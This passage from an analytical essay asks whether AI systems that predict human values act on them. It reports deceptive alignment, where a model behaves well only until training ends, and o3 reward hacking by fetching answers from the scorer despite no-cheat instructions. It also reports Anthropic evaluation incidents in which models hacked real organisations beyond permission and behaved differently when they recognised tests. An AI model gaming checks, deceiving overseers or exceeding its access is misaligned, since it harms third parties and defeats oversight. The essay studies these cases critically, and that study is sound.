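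Talbert adds that Nelkin's argument may excuse too many people. Nelkin thinks that cruelty requires a judgement with moral content, such as that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop. But many wrongdoers who are capable of such thoughts never have them. Suppose a policeman at Józefów could have seen that he was committing murder, but it didn't occur to him. He made no such judgement either, yet few of us would want to conclude that he wasn't cruel.

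## AI systems that represent human values and act on something else

An AI system could predict which acts people will call wrong more reliably than any person can, and still choose what to do by some other standard. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system would understand anything or have motives. But we can ask what information about human values it contains, and whether its choices depend on that information, without first settling whether it has a mind. Researchers can also rerun an AI system from the same moment with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a policeman or a psychopath.

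### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than we are might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for complicated goals, or a system that urgently wants to be stupid and so probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. His thesis is only about what is possible, not about which machines people are likely to build.

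The Humean theory of motivation supports the thesis. If no belief entails a desire, a machine could learn any number of moral truths without acquiring a motive to act on them. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might even work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The thesis therefore doesn't require the machine to be morally indifferent. The machine could keep counting sand because it is morally blind or because its moral motive is always outweighed.

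He also avoids claiming that such a machine would be rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be very good at planning. So Korsgaard and Smith could be right that indifference to morality is irrational, and the sand-counting machine could still exist and be very good at getting what it needs.

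Some critics object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning in arguments about dangerous machines. People who expect machines to overtake us usually mean general intelligence, which in humans seems to include the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for the narrower skill of finding means to a goal. The objection is fair against anyone who infers that a generally intelligent machine would probably have a silly goal. However, a machine could be able to question its goal without tending to give it up, and skill at finding means is enough to do a lot of harm.

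### The genie who understands the wish

Writers on AI safety often make a similar point with a story about a genie. A man wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and the result is a disaster. He concludes that the genie was too stupid to understand him, too weak to grant the wish, or malicious. He overlooks the possibility that the genie knew exactly what he meant but that this knowledge had no influence on what it did.

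A machine told to "make people happy" could predict what its programmers meant, and how horrified they would be, and still put everyone on a drip of pleasant drugs. One reply is that a machine that misread the instruction so badly would be too confused to threaten anyone, but this machine would not have misread it. Telling it to do what we mean won't help unless it already gives some weight to doing what we mean. The people who build it have to supply that weight before it is clever enough to advise them.

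The part of this argument about timing looks weaker than it once did, because language models first learn from human writing what people mean by such instructions, and developers can then train them to act accordingly. Some people go further and argue that the pessimists were wrong, because today's models mostly do what users intend rather than merely predicting it. This behavior is evidence for their view, and people pay for assistants because they carry out requests as well as understand them. But a system that usually does what its users intend may be following some other standard that usually agrees with their intentions.

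### Modelling an objective and having it

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) describe how a system could represent one objective and pursue another. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on an objective they chose. The resulting system may itself search for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from theirs. Training may adjust the system's objective until it matches the developers', which Hubinger and colleagues call internalisation. Or the system may come to represent the developers' objective as a fact about its situation while it goes on pursuing something else, which they call modelling.

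They illustrate the danger with a robot on a small grid. The developers train it to go to the top left corner, but its own objective is to reach the top right corner as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can adjust it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes right on the first run, they will correct it and it will go left from then on, reaching the right corner only once. If it goes left on both training runs, they will leave it alone, and it can go right on the other three. A robot that knows all this best achieves its own objective by going left until training ends.

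Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They think it requires that the system have an objective extending beyond the next adjustment, be able to model what its developers are selecting for, and expect the threat of adjustment to go away. They present deceptive alignment as possible and treat its likelihood as a separate question. But a system can also model people's values accurately, hide nothing, and still choose on some other basis, so the distinction between modelling values and internalising them doesn't depend on deception.

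### A choice between two acts

Suppose an airline uses an AI system to answer its customers. One night the airline cancels a flight, and a stranded passenger asks the system what she should do. The airline has to pay for a hotel if she asks for one. The system can tell her this (act A), or it can offer her a meal voucher and not mention hotels (act B). The system's objective is to save the airline money without losing customers, and by that standard A scores 4 and B scores 7. By human values, A scores 9 and B scores 2.

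A system that predicts all four scores perfectly still picks B, because 7 is more than 4 and its choice doesn't depend on the other two numbers. It may even use its prediction of how badly people would think of B to word the voucher offer so that the passenger doesn't feel cheated.

Now suppose that human values enter the system's objective with weight *w*. Act A is then worth 4 + 9*w* and act B is worth 7 + 2*w*. The system picks A only when 4 + 9*w* is greater than 7 + 2*w*, which requires *w* to be greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

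| Weight on human values | Act A (mentions the hotel) | Act B (offers a voucher) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | B |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | A |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | A |

Predicting human values better never changes *w*, but it can change the choice when *w* is high enough. Suppose *w* is 0.5, but the system wrongly predicts that A scores only 5 on human values. It then values A at 6.5 and B at 8, and picks B. If we correct its mistake, it picks A. The system was something like morally blind, and correct information was enough to fix that. When *w* is 0, information about human values can't change the choice.

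A system with a weight of 0.2 also picks B, so here it looks just like one with no weight at all. To tell them apart, we need a choice in which the decent act scores no worse on the system's other standard. If A and B both scored 7 on the airline's objective, any weight above zero would make the system pick A. Anna's choice between two identical phones at the same price had the same purpose.

Real systems don't contain a number labelled *w*, and a system may weigh the same consideration differently in different situations. The example also assumes that a system could represent human values perfectly and give them no weight. Anti-Humeans such as McDowell deny that something close to this is possible for people.

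### Would full understanding be enough?

An internalist might therefore object that a system can predict what people will condemn without understanding why it is wrong. The airline's system correctly predicts that people would give B a score of 2. On this view, if it also fully understood what it is like to be stranded at midnight with nowhere to sleep, and why this matters, it would have to have at least some motivation to mention the hotel. A machine that understood everything would understand this too, so *w* could not be zero.

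The best reply accepts that a system can predict everyone's moral verdicts without making any of its own, rather like Hare's amoralist, who uses "wrong" in inverted commas. An internalist can agree, since a system that makes no moral judgements is not a counterexample to internalism. But then a machine can be good at prediction and planning without making moral judgements, so those abilities don't guarantee that it has moral motives. Bostrom similarly replies that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a system might be superb at planning yet lack some faculty that full comprehension requires.

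Even if intelligence did bring full comprehension with it, internalism would imply only that *w* is greater than zero, not that it is greater than 3/7. A system with a weight of 0.2 would satisfy the most demanding modern internalist, and the passenger would still sleep on the airport floor. To be sure that a wise machine would also be safe, we would need the much stronger view that Mackie found in Plato, on which knowledge of the good overrules every contrary inclination.

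Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, also thinks that the argument from moral realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. He discusses a second argument, that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. In support of it, he mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had grown up among other human beings, and many were Jewish and needed no special moral insight to oppose Hitler. Dung answers that this argument depends on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Presumably a system could become better at moral reasoning as it became more intelligent and still not act on its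 conclusions.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in concrete situations.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models state with the actions they choose. The study covered twelve countries, eleven topics (such as work, health and religion) and 56 values from a standard psychological theory (including loyalty, equality and social power). For each combination of country, topic and value, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. They asked seven models how much they agreed with each value and, separately, which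 of the two actions they would choose. They asked each question in eight wordings and averaged the answers.

The models chose actions that conflicted with their stated values in 14 per cent (GPT-4o) to 19 per cent (GPT-3.5-turbo) of cases. When this happened with GPT-3.5-turbo, it had nearly always rejected a value and then chosen the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4's conflicts were mostly cases where it endorsed a value but chose an action that went against it.

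Some of the examples suggest that a mismatch between a model's stated values and its actions needn't be hypocrisy. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" as a value at work in India, then chose an action that included making decisions for a team, delegating tasks effectively and enforcing deadlines. Many modest people run a team that way. In another, a model endorsed loyalty in religious life in the United States, but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them, which a loyal person might also do. When 27 people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88 per cent of them correct. If about one action in eight didn't express the value it was meant to, some of the mismatches between values and actions aren't real.

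The larger problem is that choosing between two actions on a questionnaire is still answering a question. The airline's system might pick "tell the passenger about the hotel" every time on such a test and never tell a real passenger at night. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested fixed responses and that a forced choice may oversimplify real decisions. The way researchers ask their questions also affects the difference between stated and revealed preferences, which is the subject of *Mind the Gap* (2026). These studies are good evidence that a model's general statements don't reliably predict its more specific ones, but to find out what moves a model, we need to see how it acts.

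### Cheating that the model disowns

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, gives models long programming tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, and wrote one that fetched the correct answer from the scoring software.

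METR found this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in another set, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked there. On one task, o3 eventually did it in every run.

Older systems that exploited flaws of this kind usually had no representation of what their designers wanted. A program that circled in a boat-racing game to collect points had no concept of a race. This lack of understanding explains o3's behavior less well. After o3 produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention. METR repeated this ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

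The answer shows that o3 could tell that the plan was not what the user wanted. But METR asked only afterwards, so the answer doesn't show that o3 took this into account when making the plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions matched the user's intentions, so there it may simply have been mistaken.

METR therefore tried adding instructions to the task, with twenty runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and in most runs it still planned to exploit the flaw. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to exploit the flaw in 14 of the 20 runs. We would expect this if o3 could already work out what the user wanted, because the instructions would only have repeated it.

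METR also suggests a more charitable explanation, that a model might see the tasks as a game in which finding an unexpected solution is part of the challenge. METR admits that the story about the scientists was contrived, and the model may have been able to tell. But this explanation is less plausible for a model that has just been told not to cheat. People who attempted the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

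In terms of the airline example, o3 seems to predict the human score well but give it too little weight to affect the result, at least on tasks like these. METR thinks the likely cause is training that rewarded high scores regardless of how the model got them.

### An exercise on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a more serious case. The company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail. In each, the instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet.

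Anthropic was most concerned about a model called Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site, where fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then entered a real company's database. In the reasoning it wrote out before acting, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

At first this looks like plain ignorance. The model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would not be okay, then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. If it was sincere, it never judged its own action to be wrong. It accepted that acts of a certain kind are wrong but denied that this was one of them. Milo classifies Arendt's Eichmann the same way.

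Mythos 5 had evidence that it was dealing with real systems, and it was able to recognise that evidence. Anthropic showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these pieces came from real systems. During the incident, however, the model clearly treated its evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps. This fits rather well with Aristotle's remark that people can have knowledge without using it.

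Anthropic then altered the evidence and reran the model from points in the middle of the incident. In reruns from just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. This looks much more like indifference, because the evidence changed what the model said but not how often it went ahead.

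It wasn't completely indifferent, however. When the researchers added a line saying outright that the system it was contacting was live on the public internet, it never went ahead by the same route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A hunter who sees something move in the bushes, thinks there is a small chance that it is a child, and fires anyway is in a similar position. He doesn't believe he is shooting at a child, and he would lower his gun if someone told him he was. But he doesn't care enough about the risk to go and look. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. So it seems to have been both blind and indifferent,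 and its indifference to the risk probably helped keep it blind.

When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since. Neither blindness nor indifference describes this very well. Calling someone blind or indifferent assumes that what they see and care about is fairly stable, whereas whatever weight this model gave to the limits of its task seems to have faded as it worked.

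The other two models that Anthropic examined closely failed in different ways. One, an internal research model, spent a long time investigating whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong answer. It too read the evidence with a bias, taking 31 per cent of it as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy took 66 per cent that way. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic found that this was partly luck, because in reruns from that point the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, it always stopped, which shows that it acted on the right conclusion once it had it.

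Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice saying that it had no permission cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's systems from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit message from its operator cut it to zero. The model's problem was that it hardly ever asked about permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

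None of these models is clearly an amoralist. Each denied, or never considered, some fact that would have made the act wrong by its own account, so an internalist can say that no moral judgement failed to motivate the model.

We should also be careful about what the models "believed". In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It also tried methods of reading the model's internal states more directly. In 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one of these methods produced a description of them as real. That would suggest doubts the model didn't express, but the method sometimes produces made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

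### Testing conduct and training it

Someone who asked o3 whether it approved of cheating, or Mythos 5 whether it would attack a real company, would have got reassuring answers. Developers therefore have to test conduct separately from stated values. The incidents suggest that, besides watching whether a model does the wrong thing, developers need to change one feature of the situation at a time and see which changes affect what the model does. They could vary whether the people affected are real, whether the model has permission, or how much it gives up by choosing the decent option. Anthropic used this method to discover that Opus 4.7 responded to lack of permission but not to whether its target was real.

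Tests of conduct can also mislead, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did this only when they had said that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. Their harmful runs therefore don't show what they would do if they believed the harm was real. And if a system of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe ever existed, it would pass every test that it recognised as one.

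METR warns that penalising bad conduct in training may mainly teach a model to avoid detection. In the airline example, a penalty for every passenger who complains lowers the value of B when a complaint is likely, but it doesn't change *w*, so the system will still pick B for passengers who seem unlikely to complain. METR thinks it may be better to fix the flaw in the scoring so that cheating no longer raises the score during training.

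Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, is more ambitious. It gives reasons for that conduct because the company hopes the model will come to share them. But a model could learn from such a document to state the reasons fluently, and to predict which acts they count against, without its choices depending on them any more than before. Smith's voter was moved by his friend's arguments only because he was already disposed to act on his moral judgements, and training would have to give a model a similar disposition.

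There is good evidence that training can change how a model behaves when its task and its limits conflict. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 in two ways. One copy got more exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits. In some of these, the task was impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted this and did not try to get round the obstacle. The other copy became the released version. The researchers scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 for how far they twisted evidence or rules to suit themselves. The half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the copy with the extra exercises 2.8, and the released version 4.1. Anthropic had left out early versions of such exercises because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

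Training can also worsen a model's behaviour in situations that the training didn't cover. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, in flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In a simulation based on a real attack on another company, this version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while the eight ordinary models that Anthropic tested never did.

These experiments show that rewards change conduct, but not whether reasons do. The exercises rewarded the model for stopping, and it may have learnt to stop without learning why. Some of the other evidence is discouraging. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then justified taking part in it when running a business in a test. An explicit instruction not to cheat hardly affected o3. But a notice about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour considerably, so a relevant consideration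 can sometimes move a model when it is presented at the right moment.

A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model to behave the same way, explain the reasons to only one of them, and then give both a problem that the training hadn't covered. If the explanations changed what moves the model, the copy that received them should do better on the new problem, even when nobody asks it about its values.
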